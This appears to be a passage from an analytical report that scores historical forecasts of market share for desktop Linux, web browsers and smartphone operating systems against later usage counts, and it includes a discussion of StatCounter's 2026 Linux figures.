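The date depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. At the rate of those nine months, Linux would have passed 50% in 2011 and an impossible 100% in 2012. If its share had doubled every year, it would have passed 50% in late 2013, close to Maguire's date. But in 2006 Linux grew only from 0.29% to 0.37%, and at that rate it would not have passed 50% until 2024. A difference of less than half a percentage point in a web survey therefore moved the forecast by 13 years.

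Maguire's forecast was conditional, but Linux was on 1.28% of desktops in June 2015, and Windows was on about nine in ten, according to Fortune (2015). A forecast that Linux's share would not change from 2007 would have been off by about half a percentage point.

*Prediction result* (2015), a blog post, revisits its author's 2005 prediction that 30% of corporate desktops would run Linux or a similar open source system within ten years. The author found two figures for Linux, 1.28% from Net Applications' NetMarketShare and 5.2% from w3schools, a site for people learning to build websites. Neither covered corporate desktops specifically, but the author concluded that the forecast was clearly wrong. The author's employer required Linux for everyone who handled sensitive information, and working at such a company could easily lead someone to overestimate how common Linux is elsewhere.

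The table scores the three forecasts that stated or implied a share. It treats "dominant" as 50% and uses surveys of all desktops because nobody seems to have counted corporate desktops separately.

| Forecast | Forecast share | Nearest count | Error in points | Forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 2003, for 2008 | 20% of large-company desktops | 0.79% (June 2008) | +19 | 25 |
| *Prediction result*, 2005, for 2015 | 30% of corporate desktops | 1.28% (June 2015) | +29 | 23 |
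| Maguire, 2007, for 2014 | 50% of all desktops | 1.28% (June 2015) | +49 | 39 |

In 2008 a historian of computing wrote that open source enthusiasts might expect to see Microsoft humbled and Linux on every desktop, but added, "Personally, I wouldn't bet on it." The historian was right, as Windows still had most of the desktop market in 2026. This was a safe prediction, though, since none of the forecasts above came close to predicting Linux on every desktop.

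The historian's other predictions were more useful. The historian expected established software companies to adopt open source methods and the two sides of the industry to converge. Microsoft, which now runs much of its own business on Linux, is a good example. The historian also predicted that software delivered over the internet might be the next big change, but thought something nobody had yet imagined was at least as likely. Online software did become very important, but the forecast deserves little credit because it was hedged so heavily that it could hardly have failed.

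### Why a free system that worked stayed small

Siemens was probably right that office workers could use Linux. The main obstacle was that PC makers installed Windows on most new machines, so Windows was the default and Linux gained only the users who chose it. Between December 2006 and September 2007, Vista's share of desktops rose from 0.16% to 7.38%, a gain 16 times as large as Linux's. Maguire estimated that at least a tenth of Windows users bought a new PC each year, which would account for nearly all of Vista's gain even if nobody decided to upgrade.

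Preinstallation also made Linux's price advantage harder to see. The price of a new PC already included Windows, so replacing it with a free system saved the buyer nothing on that machine. Large companies with their own licence agreements could save more, which is one reason Siemens limited its forecast to them.

The second obstacle was a lack of applications. In 2004 the analyst Stacey Quandt told the news site InternetNews that many software companies still did not support Linux and were "sitting on the fence". Linux had few users, so these companies had little reason to spend money on supporting it, and without their programs people had little reason to move to Linux. One missing program could stop a company from switching. If a tenth of its staff needed software that ran only on Windows, the company would have to keep supporting Windows for them and would lose much of the administrative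 saving that Siemens had promised.

File formats caused similar trouble. The office programs that Siemens tested could open Microsoft Office files but did not always preserve complicated layouts or macros (small programs stored inside documents). A company could retrain its own staff, but its customers and suppliers went on sending Microsoft files.

Retraining was expensive even on McNutt's estimate of two days per worker. For 10,000 workers, that is 20,000 working days, or roughly 90 years of one person's work. McNutt replied that a Windows upgrade cost the same, but a company could avoid both costs by keeping what it had, and many did. Forrester found Vista on only 2% of company PCs in late 2007, months after its release. If companies were this slow to change versions of Windows, a forecast that a fifth of their PCs would move to a different system within five years needed very strong evidence.

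The licence was also a small part of what companies spent on computing. The historian estimated that writing code made up only 10% to 15% of the cost of a software product, and the rest went to marketing, support and other work. Companies that sold open source software had similar costs, so open source did not change most customers' total bill much.

PC games offer a partial test of this explanation, because the games company Valve removed two of the obstacles. It sells a handheld computer, the Steam Deck, with Valve's version of Linux already installed, and it developed software that runs Windows games on Linux. In Valve's survey of users of Steam, its games store, Windows fell from just over 96% to just over 92% in the five years to April 2026 as Linux rose, according to Ars Technica's *The RAMpocalypse has bought Microsoft valuable time in the fight against SteamOS* (2026). Linux gained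 more share there than it did in the whole desktop market between 2003 and 2015. But by September 2026 Linux was at 3.05%, down 0.85 points in a month, and Windows was back at 95%, according to Steam (2026). About a sixth of the Linux users had Valve's system, so most of them had probably installed Linux themselves. For these players, being able to run their games may have mattered more than preinstallation.

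### The jump of 2026

In 2026 Linux seemed to be making the breakthrough that forecasters had predicted. StatCounter, which counts page views on more than a million websites that use its tracking code, put Linux at 2.88% of desktop use worldwide in February, according to It's FOSS. Its June figures were 4.39% for Linux and 56.55% for Windows, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026). Windows had apparently lost more than a fifth of the market within a few months.

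Most of that loss was a change in labelling. StatCounter had put about 21% of page views into a category called "Unknown". In July it corrected the June figures to 72% for Windows and 5.59% for Linux, according to DoNews' *StatCounter更正6月桌面系统数据* (2026). That item is machine-written, but removing the unknown page views and dividing the remaining shares by 78.5% gives exactly the same figures. This method assumes that the unknown traffic had the same mix of systems as the rest.

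In North America, Linux's share rose from 5.52% in June to 10.65% in July. Linuxiac's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026) reported that "Unknown" had made up 9.24% of the region's page views in June and shrank as Linux rose. Linux Magazine's *Linux Surpasses Double-Digit Market Share* (2026) also gives reclassification as the most likely cause, meaning that StatCounter had begun to recognise Linux users whose privacy settings had previously hidden their operating system.

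This is arithmetically possible, but only if Linux's share of the unknown traffic was unusually high. Spreading that traffic across all systems in proportion, as in the worldwide correction, would raise Linux's June share from 5.52% to only about 6.1%. Explaining the whole jump would require about 55% of the unknown page views to have come from Linux, about nine times its share of the traffic StatCounter could identify.

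The main rival explanation is bot traffic. AI agents and other automated programs often run on Linux servers, and StatCounter may record the pages they open as desktop use. Windows Latest (2026) checked desktop traffic data from Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the web's traffic and tries to tell people from bots. In North America, Linux accounted for about 16% of all desktop requests but only 4.7% of those Cloudflare judged to be human. *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven* (Harper, 2026) reported the same explanation.

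If Linux's share among people was 4.7%, about seven bot page views for every 100 human ones would be enough to raise the measured share to 10.65%. Differences between countries also suggest that bots played a part. StatCounter's July figure was 11.87% in the United States and 3.83% in Canada, according to Slashdot's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026). There is no obvious reason for Americans to have switched to Linux so much faster than Canadians, but the United States has far more data centres for bots to run in. Bots and reclassification may both have contributed, and the published figures don't separate them.

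Real switching can explain only a small part of the jump. Linux Magazine suggested that Valve's new Linux-based games computer, the Steam Machine, was a cause. It was reportedly selling more than 15,000 units a week, or about 65,000 a month, but a five-point rise in North America would take millions of new Linux machines.

The worldwide figure came back down in later months. The table combines the numbers above with a July figure, apparently worldwide, from AbcLinuxu's *Statcounter* and later figures from Langner (2026) in *LinuxPULSE*. The figure for September and October follows from Langner's three-month average.

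| StatCounter, 2026 | Linux share of desktop page views worldwide |
|---|---|
| February | 2.88% |
| June, as first published | 4.39% |
| June, corrected | 5.59% |
| July | 7.53% |
| August | 8.76% |
| September and October, average | about 5.0% |
| November | 6.12% |

A forecast made in February that Linux would reach 8% in 2026 would have come true in August but looked wrong by September. The June correction is an exception to the usual rule of scoring a forecast against the first published figure, because that figure was a mistake. Averages over several months and sources are safer. For September to November, Langner gives 3.7% in Valve's survey, 5.4% from StatCounter and 6.7% among Firefox users. Most of these sources were higher than a year earlier, so desktop Linux seems to be growing, but all of them are far below the 20% that Siemens expected by 2008.

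## Browser forecasts, 2004 to 2013

A new browser is much easier to adopt than a new operating system because it installs in minutes, costs nothing and can sit beside the old one. This gave open source browsers a better chance against Microsoft than desktop Linux had, although Windows came with Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer.

In 1998 Netscape, whose browser was losing users to Internet Explorer, published its source code. The Mozilla project built on that code and released the Firefox browser in November 2004. In the last quarter of that year Explorer had 91.35% of the market and Firefox 3.66%, according to the Net Applications figures in Wikipedia's *Usage share of web browsers*.

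Browser shares had already surprised people once. In April 1997, 81% of respondents to the GVU survey of web users expected to be using Netscape a year later, and 12% expected to be using Explorer. By March 1998, Netscape's share was 57% and Explorer's was 42%, according to one count.

### Two forecasts that Firefox would catch Explorer

In early 2009 PC World published a forecast based on a single year of Net Applications data. ABC News' *Projection* (2009) reprinted it with the arithmetic. Between January 2008 and January 2009, Explorer's share fell from 75.47% to 67.55%, a relative loss of about 10.5%, while Firefox's rose from 16.98% to 21.53%, a relative gain of about 26.8%. PC World applied the same percentage changes to each of the next three years. The table adds a further year and a column for all other browsers, which PC World did not calculate.

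| January | Explorer | Firefox | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (actual) | 67.55% | 21.53% | 10.92% |
| 2010 | 60.46% | 27.30% | 12.24% |
| 2011 | 54.12% | 34.62% | 11.26% |
| 2012 | 48.44% | 43.90% | 7.66% |
| 2013 | 43.36% | 55.66% | 0.98% |

The last column shows a problem with the method. PC World noted that Safari, Chrome and Opera had all gained share over the past year, yet its forecast left them with less in 2012 than they had in 2009. By 2014 the method would have given Explorer and Firefox a combined 109% of the market. Compounding also increased Firefox's yearly gain from 5.8 points in the first year to 9.3 in the third.

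In May 2009 Asa Dotzler, Mozilla's director of community development, extrapolated browser market shares in a straight line. *IE Losing 10% Market Share Every Two Years*, a Slashdot post by mjasay, reported that Dotzler's data showed Firefox gaining about five points a year and Explorer losing about five, so Firefox could pass Explorer as early as January 2013. That date roughly fits those rates. The gap was 46 points in January 2009, and closing it by 10 points a year would take until August 2013. It had narrowed by 12.5 points in the previous year, a pace that would have closed it in September 2012.

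The iTnews headline *Mozilla predicts Firefox majority by 2013* overstated Dotzler's forecast. If the two browsers' shares had each moved five points a year, they would have met at about 44.5%, so neither would have had a majority.

Dotzler was struck by how steady the trends were and said that "browser releases aren't having any major impact on the macro trends". That was a fair description of new versions of Explorer and Firefox. But a trend line on which Firefox gains exactly the share that Explorer loses leaves none for a third browser, such as Chrome, which Google had released in September 2008.

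### Page views and visitors

The two main counters of browser use disagreed so much that a forecast could be right by one count and wrong by the other. StatCounter counts page views, while Net Applications counted unique visitors. If one person opens 90 pages in Chrome and two people open 15 pages each in Explorer, Chrome has 75% of the page views but only a third of the visitors.

In August 2009, Net Applications also began weighting its figures by the number of internet users in each country, and it revised its older figures to match. This probably raised Explorer's reported share, because Explorer was especially strong in China. StatCounter did not weight its figures.

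Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) reported that Explorer fell below half of the market for the first time on StatCounter in September 2010, at 49.87%, while Net Applications still had it at almost 60%. By June 2012 the two figures were 32% and 54%. StatCounter then had Chrome level with Explorer, while Net Applications had Chrome at about a third of Explorer's share. If the difference came only from page views, the average Chrome user would have been opening nearly three times as many pages as the average Explorer user, so country weighting must explain part of it.

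StatCounter (2012) defended counting page views, arguing that they reflect how often people use each browser and capture people who use more than one. But page views can include pages that nobody looked at. In 2008 an antivirus program that checked links automatically, while identifying itself as Explorer 6, produced almost ten times as much traffic as human clicks did. Chrome sometimes loaded pages in advance that the user never opened. StatCounter stopped counting those pages on 1 May 2012 and saw no noticeable effect.

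In the terms used for other markets, StatCounter measures usage, and Net Applications measured something closer to installed base. Both measures are reasonable for different purposes.

### Explorer lost and Chrome gained

PC World's forecast for January 2012 used Net Applications data, and the nearest figure available from that source is the average for the first quarter of 2012.

| | Forecast | Net Applications | Error in points | StatCounter | Error in points |
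|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 48.4% | 53.2% | −4.7 | 37.5% | +11.0 |
| Firefox | 43.9% | 20.8% | +23.1 | 24.8% | +19.1 |
| Chrome | none | 18.8% | | 28.4% | |

PC World predicted Explorer's decline fairly well. A forecast of no change would have missed by 14.4 points on Net Applications' count, three times PC World's error. Dotzler's rate of five points a year was even more accurate. Subtracting it from Explorer's January 2009 share gives 52.6%, less than a point from the actual figure.

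The forecasts for Firefox were very inaccurate. Its share barely changed between early 2009 and early 2012 by Net Applications' count, so PC World's error was about 32 times that of a no-change forecast. Dotzler's rate would have put Firefox at 36.5%, almost 16 points too high.

Chrome gained almost as much browser share as Explorer lost. On StatCounter, from January 2009 to January 2012, Explorer fell by 28.0 percentage points, Chrome rose by 27.0 and Firefox fell by 2.3. Net Applications recorded smaller changes in the same proportions. These totals don't show who switched to what, but they suggest that Chrome grew at least partly by displacing Explorer, not only through new uses. Total desktop page views would have had to grow by 75% over those three years for Explorer's page views to hold steady.

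Chrome's rise may have been hard to foresee in 2009, when its share was still tiny. After a year it had 2.84% on Net Applications and about 3.6% on StatCounter, according to *Chrome Market Share* (Cutts, 2009). Its share was 9% among visitors to the blog of Cutts, who worked at Google, another case of a technical audience using a browser at a much higher rate than the public.

Extrapolating from Chrome's first months would not have given a reliable forecast. Its share on StatCounter rose from 1.03% in September 2008 to 2.42% in May 2009, the month of Dotzler's forecast. A straight line through those two points reaches 8.7% in May 2012, when the actual share was 32.4%. Compound growth gives 8.7% for May 2010, which is almost exactly right, but it then gives 31% for May 2011, when the actual share was 19%, and an impossible 113% for May 2012. Chrome's actual share in 2011 and 2012 fell between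 the two projections, which is why researchers have fitted S-shaped growth equations to Chrome and Firefox data.

Some readers of mjasay's post doubted the straight-line forecasts. They argued that companies whose internal programs needed Explorer would stop its decline, and one guessed that its share would never fall much below two-thirds of the market, though StatCounter already had it lower than that. Another reader made a better objection, asking, "What if in 2011 Mozilla screws up royally?" According to Tom's Hardware's *Reasons Why Firefox Could Become a Top Browser Again* (2012), 2011 was a very bad year for Mozilla. Firefox 4 came out in March, months late, and Mozilla alienated business users.

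Google had advantages that Mozilla lacked. It could advertise Chrome on its search page and on YouTube, and it updated the browser silently. It was also one of Mozilla's main supporters. In early 2008, before Chrome existed, the Stanford student project *Firefox Market Dynamics* predicted that Firefox would become the "central hub" of people's data and described Google as Mozilla's close collaborator on web applications. The project's data did not include Google as a competitor because Google was still a partner.

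### Forecasting Chrome, 2011 and 2012

By June 2011 Chrome had 20.7% of the market, up from 2.8% two years earlier, according to StatCounter's *Chrome Breaks 20% Globally in June* (2011). In July the website-monitoring company Pingdom projected the trend of the previous six months forward in *Google Chrome's amazing growth spurt*, and forecast that Chrome would pass Firefox by November 2011, pass Explorer by June 2012 and have more than 50% by November 2012.

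The first forecast was exactly right. On StatCounter, Chrome had 25.69% in November 2011 and Firefox 25.23%. The second was a month late, since Chrome passed Explorer in May 2012, by 32.43% to 32.12%. Pingdom's third forecast was about two years too early. Chrome had 34.2% in September 2012 and about 38% in January 2013, and did not pass 50% until the second half of 2014.

The second date, for Chrome passing Explorer, was partly luck. Pingdom did not publish monthly figures in its text, but compounding StatCounter's changes from December 2010 to June 2011 reproduces all three of Pingdom's dates. On that calculation, Chrome would have had 39.9% in June 2012 and Explorer 37.6%. The actual figures were 32.8% and 32.3%. The calculated shares were too high by about seven and five points, so the errors largely cancelled and the crossing date was almost right. The calculated shares of Chrome, Explorer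 and Firefox alone add up to nearly 102%.

In early 2012 Pingdom (2012) repeated the exercise with a full year of data. Chrome's share had grown by an average of 5.08% a month, and Pingdom expected it to approach 50% by the end of the year and pass it early in 2013. Pingdom acknowledged that it had projected each browser separately without checking that the total came to 100%. Its growth rates give a total of about 113% for January 2013. Scaling the shares to total 100% would have cut Chrome's forecast from 51.5% to 45.7% and removed almost half of the forecast's error. Pingdom also correctly wrote that a slowdown would only delay a majority for Chrome.

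Other forecasters used the same data to forecast over different periods. exde601e's *predicting browser market share 2011* (2011), an October blog post, forecast end-of-year shares and came within a percentage point for Explorer, Firefox and Chrome. In March 2012 Tom's Hardware forecast that Chrome would have a share of about 37% at the end of the year. The table compares Chrome's forecast shares with StatCounter's counts, using the January 2013 count for the end of 2012. Pingdom's forecast shares are calculated from its method.

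| Forecast | Horizon | Forecast share | Actual share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exde601e, for December 2011 | under 3 months | 27.3% | 27.3% | 0.0 |
| Pingdom 2011, for November 2011 | 5 months | 27.2% | 25.7% | +1.5 |
| Tom's Hardware, for end of 2012 | 9 months | 37% | 38.1% | −1.1 |
| Pingdom 2011, for June 2012 | 12 months | 39.9% | 32.8% | +7.2 |
| Pingdom 2012, for January 2013 | 12 months | 51.5% | 38.1% | +13.4 |

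Pingdom's method worked for about half a year and then failed, because it assumed that Chrome would keep growing by the same percentage, and Chrome's growth slowed. Its 2011 forecast for the following June was still better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 12 points. Its 2012 forecast was worse than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by less than 10 points.

Tom's Hardware said browser trends had been predictable for about six months at a time, because people take about that long to react to changes in a browser. Because it expected Chrome's growth to slow, its Chrome forecast was the best of the longer-range ones. Its Firefox forecast relied instead on Mozilla's planned features. It expected Firefox to start growing by July 2012 and head towards 28%, but Firefox had about 22.5% in January 2013. It thought Explorer could drop to 25%, but Explorer still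 had 32%.

The forecast dates also depended on which counter was used. eTeknix's *Chrome on target to overtake Firefox by the end of 2011* (2011) reported that StatCounter's trend showed Chrome passing Firefox by the end of 2011, while Net Applications put it in mid-2012. Chrome passed Firefox on time in StatCounter's data, but in Net Applications' data Firefox was still just ahead in the third quarter of 2012, by 19.9% to 19.4%.

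### Did open source win?

Chrome is a proprietary browser built on an open source base, Chromium. Google adds its own components and distributes Chrome under its own licence, so Chrome doesn't count as open source. But classifying it only as proprietary would miss that Google can't stop competitors from using the Chromium code.

Whether Dotzler's forecast came true depends on which browser is treated as Explorer's challenger and on which service's usage figures are used. The table compares three possible challengers with Explorer near the forecast date.

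| Challenger | StatCounter, January 2013 | Net Applications, third quarter of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | behind, 22.5% to 32.3% | behind, 19.9% to 53.5% |
| Chrome | ahead, 38.1% to 32.3% | behind, 19.4% to 53.5% |
| Firefox and Chrome together | ahead, 60.6% to 32.3% | behind, 39.3% to 53.5% |

Dotzler's forecast about Firefox failed. Firefox passed Explorer on StatCounter in the first half of 2016, three years late. By then Firefox had lost half its peak share of 32%, but Explorer had fallen faster. The same forecast about all browsers with an open source base would have been too cautious, because Firefox and Chrome together passed Explorer on StatCounter in January 2011.

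In January 2020 Microsoft released a new version of Edge, Explorer's successor, built on Chromium, the code that Google had published. Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) lists Brave, Opera, Vivaldi and Samsung Internet among the other browsers that use Chromium's engine, Blink, to turn a page's code into what appears on screen. Firefox has its own engine, Gecko. Apple's Safari is proprietary but uses WebKit, an open source engine that grew out of a Linux browser.

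StatCounter's desktop shares for September 2026 divide up as follows.

| Type of browser | Main examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open source product | Firefox | 6.0% |
| Proprietary product built on Chromium | Chrome (65.7%), Edge (14.6%), Opera (2.1%) | 82.3% |
| Proprietary product built on another open source engine | Safari | 7.7% |
| Others | | 4.0% |

Open source therefore has either 6% or 96% of the desktop browser market, depending on whether one counts the finished browser or its engine. The exact shares are uncertain, but not by enough to close a 90-point gap. StatCounter's desktop figures for 2026 have already needed one large correction, and September highs for Edge and Safari did not last into October (Cubbins, 2026, *Fresh stats reveal Chrome bouncing back in desktop browser market share*).

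Firefox had 5.64% of the desktop browser market in November 2026, up from 4.26% a year earlier (Cubbins, 2026, *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*). At the end of 2004, Firefox and the older Mozilla browser together had about 4.5%, according to Net Applications. These figures come from different counters, but fully open source browsers seem to have about the same share as they did then. Explorer's dominance ended as forecast, and most desktop browsing now runs on open source code whose development Google leads.

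## Smartphone forecasts, 2009 to 2016

Android, like Chrome, has an open source core, and it too grew much faster than forecasters expected. In early 2009 it ran on 1.6% of new smartphones. Symbian, used mainly on Nokia phones, led with 49.3%, followed by BlackBerry with 19.9%, Apple's iPhone with 10.8% and Microsoft's Windows Mobile with 10.3%. By 2016, according to Gartner (2018), Android had 84.8%, the iPhone 14.4% and all others 0.8%.

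Gartner and IDC published several long-range forecasts during those years, and every one of them was too low for Android.

### Symbian in first place, 2009 and 2010

In October 2009 Gartner forecast that Symbian would still lead the smartphone market in 2012 with 39%, followed by Android with 14.5%, just ahead of the iPhone, according to The Register's *Android to overtake iPhone in 2012*. Gartner's Ken Dulaney explained that Google licensed Android to many phone makers, while only Apple made iPhones. Datamation soon reported a revised forecast of 37.4% for Symbian and 18% for Android.

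The Register described the first version as a forecast for the last quarter of 2012, but the forecast total of 522 million smartphones fits a whole year. According to Gartner (2014), people bought 208 million smartphones in that quarter and 680 million in the year. Android had 66.4% of the year's sales, so even the revised forecast was 48 points too low. Gartner had expected sales of 94.5 million Android phones, but people bought 452 million. Symbian had at most 6.9%. Android's share in the last quarter was 69.7%, according to GSMonline.pl's *Sprzedaż telefonów i smartfonów w 2012 r*.

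Another research firm, Informa, got the order of the platforms more nearly right. In March 2009 it predicted that Android would pass the iPhone by 2012 (Kobie (2009), in *Open source to help Android overtake iPhone by 2012*). Android did so in 2010, on Gartner's figures. But Informa also expected Symbian to stay ahead of Android. In September 2010 it forecast that Android would outsell Symbian in 2012, by 142 million phones to 137 million, and would have 540 million users by 2015, according to Middleton (2010), in *As smartphone users rocket, Android ousts Symbian*. Android took the lead in the last quarter of 2010, by the IDC count that TWICE (2011) reported. In 2013 alone, people bought 759 million Android phones, more than the total number of users Informa had forecast for 2015.

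IDC and Gartner published new forecasts for 2014 in the same month as Informa, and both still put Symbian first. IDC gave Symbian 32.9% and Android 24.6%, according to Kolakowski (2010), in *Android, Windows Phone Will Lead Smartphone Market Surge*. Gartner put them almost level at 30.2% and 29.6%, according to Zawya's *Gartner says Android to become No. 2 worldwide mobile operating system* (2010). Gartner acknowledged that Android was reaching second place almost two years earlier than it had predicted in 2009. With less than four months of 2010 left, it also underestimated Android's share for that year, predicting 17.7% when the final figure was 22.7%.

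At least one journalist saw that these numbers were too low. In *The pros weigh in*, Weintraub (2010) argued that many Americans on two-year contracts had never had the chance to choose an Android phone, because the first one was less than two years old. Even so, Weintraub expected Android to pass Symbian by the end of 2012, two years later than it did. In *The mobile world according to Gartner*, the columnist Elmer-DeWitt (2010) suggested checking Gartner's forecast in September 2014. Android's share that year was 80.7% and Symbian's was less than 1% (Gartner, 2015).

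### Windows Phone in second place, 2011 to 2013

In early 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Windows Phone, Microsoft's successor to Windows Mobile. Forecasters then cut Symbian's projected share to near zero and ranked Windows Phone second. In March IDC predicted that Windows Phone would have 20.9% of the market in 2015, behind Android with 45.4% and ahead of the iPhone with 15.3%, according to Global Nerdy (2012). Gartner's April forecast, in domain-b's *Android gain 49 % global smartphone OS market by end 2012* (2011), was similar, with Android at 48.8%, Windows Phone at 19.5%, the iPhone at 17.2% and BlackBerry at 11.1%. But in May Pyramid Research predicted that Windows Phone would lead in 2015 with almost 40%.

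In June 2011, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market Expected to Grow 55% in 2011* cut the company's forecast of Android's market share to 43.8%. A year later, IDC said Windows Phone would not reach second place until 2016, later than it had previously forecast, as PocketGamer.biz's *Windows Phone to topple iOS worldwide by 2016* reported. In December 2012, it forecast that Windows Phone would instead be third, with 11.4%, according to TelecomLead's *Android's share in mobile OS may drop to 63.8% in 2016*. IDC's *Worldwide Mobile Phone Market Forecast to Grow 7.3% in 2013* (2013) still forecast a 10.2% share for Windows Phone in 2017.

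The table shows each forecast share, with its error in percentage points in brackets. The "no change" column gives the error from assuming that Android would keep the share the firm gave it for the year of the forecast or, for the 2009 forecast, the first quarter of that year.

| Forecast | For | Forecast leader | Android | Android, no change | iPhone | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2009 | 2012 | Symbian | 14.5% (−51.9) | −64.8 | 13.7% (−5.4) | 12.8% (+10.3) |
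| Gartner, revised | 2012 | Symbian | 18.0% (−48.4) | −64.8 | 13.6% (−5.5) | 9.0% (+6.5) |
| IDC, September 2010 | 2014 | Symbian | 24.6% (−56.9) | −65.2 | 10.9% (−3.9) | 9.8% (+7.1) |
| Gartner, September 2010 | 2014 | Symbian | 29.6% (−51.1) | −63.0 | 14.9% (−0.5) | 3.9% (+1.1) |
| IDC, March 2011 | 2015 | Android | 45.4% (−36.2) | −42.1 | 15.3% (−0.6) | 20.9% (+19.0) |
| Gartner, April 2011 | 2015 | Android | 48.8% (−32.8) | −43.1 | 17.2% (+1.3) | 19.5% (+17.6) |
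| IDC, June 2011 | 2015 | Android | 43.8% (−37.8) | −42.7 | 16.9% (+1.0) | 20.3% (+18.4) |
| IDC, June 2012 | 2016 | Android | 52.9% (−32.1) | −24.0 | 19.0% (+4.7) | 19.2% (+18.8) |
| IDC, December 2012 | 2016 | Android | 63.8% (−21.2) | −16.7 | 19.1% (+4.8) | 11.4% (+11.0) |
| IDC, September 2013 | 2017 | Android | 68.3% (−17.6) | −10.6 | 17.9% (+3.9) | 10.2% (+10.1) |

The forecast errors are measured against each firm's own count for 2014, IDC's late-2016 estimate for 2016 and Gartner's counts for the other years. IDC's 2014 figures come from Display Daily's *Android 2014 Share Eclipses Total 2013 Smartphone Market* and its 2016 estimate from Thurrott's *Smartphone Growth is Flat in 2016*. The choice of firm matters little here, since IDC put Android's 2014 share at 81.5%, less than a percentage point above Gartner's figure.

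Gartner's four quarterly counts for 2015 give annual shares of 81.6% for Android, 15.9% for the iPhone and 1.9% for Windows. The annual change reported in Gartner (2017) implies the same Android share. Scoring the 2015 forecasts against the fourth quarter alone would barely change the results, because Android then had 80.7%, the iPhone 17.7% and Windows 1.1%, according to Gartner (2016).

### Did the revisions help?

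The errors for Android shrank over time, but mostly because Android's share was already much higher when the later forecasts came out. Every forecast through June 2011 was more accurate than assuming no change, by 5 to 16 points. All three later forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change, because IDC expected Android to lose share and it kept gaining.

Some revisions made forecasts less accurate. Between March and June 2011, IDC cut its forecast of Android's 2015 share, which moved the forecast 1.6 points further from the actual share. In September 2010, Gartner forecast that Windows would have a 3.9% share in 2014, close to the actual 2.8%. Seven months later it forecast 19.5% for 2015, a revision it made "solely by virtue of" the Nokia alliance. That forecast was off by 17.6 points, while assuming that Windows would keep its 2011 share of about 5.6% would have given an error of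 3.7 points.

The most useful revision came in December 2012, when IDC raised its forecast of Android's 2016 share by 10.9 points, removing a third of the error. Its March 2011 forecast had already failed within the year. BetaNews' *IDC says I won't have to kiss Steve Ballmer's feet* pointed out that IDC had expected Android to have 39.5% in 2011 and Windows 5.5%, but the actual figures were 49.2% and 1.2%.

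The forecasts for the iPhone were much better. Of the four made from September 2010 to June 2011, all but IDC's first came within 1.3 points. Gartner correctly assumed that Apple would protect its profit margins instead of cutting prices to win market share, which would limit sales in poorer countries. Gartner was also right that Android's biggest opportunity was in cheaper phones, especially in emerging markets, but greatly underestimated its size.

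The forecasts for 2014 and 2015 put BlackBerry's market share between 11% and 17%, but it was less than 1% in both years.

### Nokia's customers

Gartner expected Symbian's users to move to Windows Phone, according to LinuxDevices (2011). It forecast that Symbian would lose 37.5 percentage points of market share between 2010 and 2015 and that Windows would gain 15.3, about two-fifths as much. In March 2011, IDC forecast a loss of 20.7 points for Symbian between 2011 and 2015 and a gain of 15.4 for Windows, about three-quarters as much.

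Almost none of this happened. By Gartner's counts, annual Symbian sales fell by at least 64 million phones from 2010 to 2012, while Windows sales rose by less than 5 million. Even if all the additional Windows phones went to former Symbian customers, they replaced no more than 7% of the lost sales.

One reason was that Nokia announced the end of Symbian long before it had Windows phones to sell. IDC later called the result an "Osborne-like effect", after a 1980s computer maker whose customers stopped buying its current model once they heard about the next one. IDC said that Android and the iPhone gained the share that Symbian lost. In March 2011, the month IDC first forecast that Windows Phone would rank second, Redmond Magazine's *Smartphone Market To Grow* quoted a warning about this from Larry Dignan of the technology news site ZDNet. Dignan said that Nokia was in effect taking a year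 off, and that customers who left in 2011 "may not come back". By spring 2012, Nokia's share of smartphones was 8%, down from 29% little more than a year before, according to the mobile industry consultant Tomi Ahonen, quoted by Global Nerdy.

The forecasters had also treated Nokia's customers as loyal. Weintraub noticed in 2010 that Symbian and BlackBerry phones had a large share of sales but barely appeared in statistics on mobile web browsing. Their owners apparently used them much like ordinary phones. With few apps to lose, they could easily switch brands when they wanted a better smartphone.

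Informa analyst Malik Kamal-Saadi thought that Nokia might adopt Android, and that Android would then have a monopoly like that of Windows on PCs (Weintraub (2010), in *Analyst*). Android reached about four-fifths of the market without Nokia.

Windows Phone depended heavily on Nokia, which made 76% of all Windows phones in 2012, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Android, Apple extend smartphone lead on Windows, BlackBerry* (2013). In September 2013 Microsoft agreed to buy Nokia's phone business. Campus Technology's *Smart Phones To Surpass 1 Billion Units This Year* (2013) reported that IDC then expected other makers' support for Windows Phone to fade but still forecast that Windows would more than double its share by 2017.

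### A market growing by half each year

Smartphone sales grew so fast that a company could not keep its market share by selling only to its existing customers. IDC counted 494.5 million sales in 2011 and 722.4 million in 2012, an increase of 46%. Even if Symbian had sold as many phones in 2012 as in 2010, its share would have fallen from 37.6% to about 16%. To keep its share, Nokia had to win new smartphone buyers as fast as its competitors did.

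Many of these buyers were replacing simpler mobile phones. Between 2012 and 2013, annual smartphone sales rose by 288 million, while sales of other mobile phones fell by 227 million. Android phones were available at almost every price, and their annual sales grew by 384 million from 2010 to 2012, about as much as the whole smartphone market grew. Annual iPhone sales grew by 84 million over the same period. Android took some sales from Symbian, but much more of its growth came from new smartphone buyers.

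Forecasters misjudged the speed of this growth as well as its direction. In September 2010 Gartner estimated that Android would gain almost 14 points of market share that year, but it forecast a gain of only 4.5 points in 2011 and about 2.5 points a year after that, without explaining the sudden slowdown. The browser forecasters who expected Chrome's growth to continue unchecked made the opposite mistake.

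A simple trend line would have predicted Android's 2012 market share better than Gartner did. Android rose from 9.6% of smartphone sales in the first quarter of 2010 to 36.0% a year later, according to DeviceGuru's *Android market share grows 400%* (2011). A straight line through those two points gives about 72% for 2012, which was 6 points too high. Gartner's April 2011 forecast of 49.2% was 17 points too low. But the line would have passed 100% in the middle of 2013, so it could not have forecast 2015.

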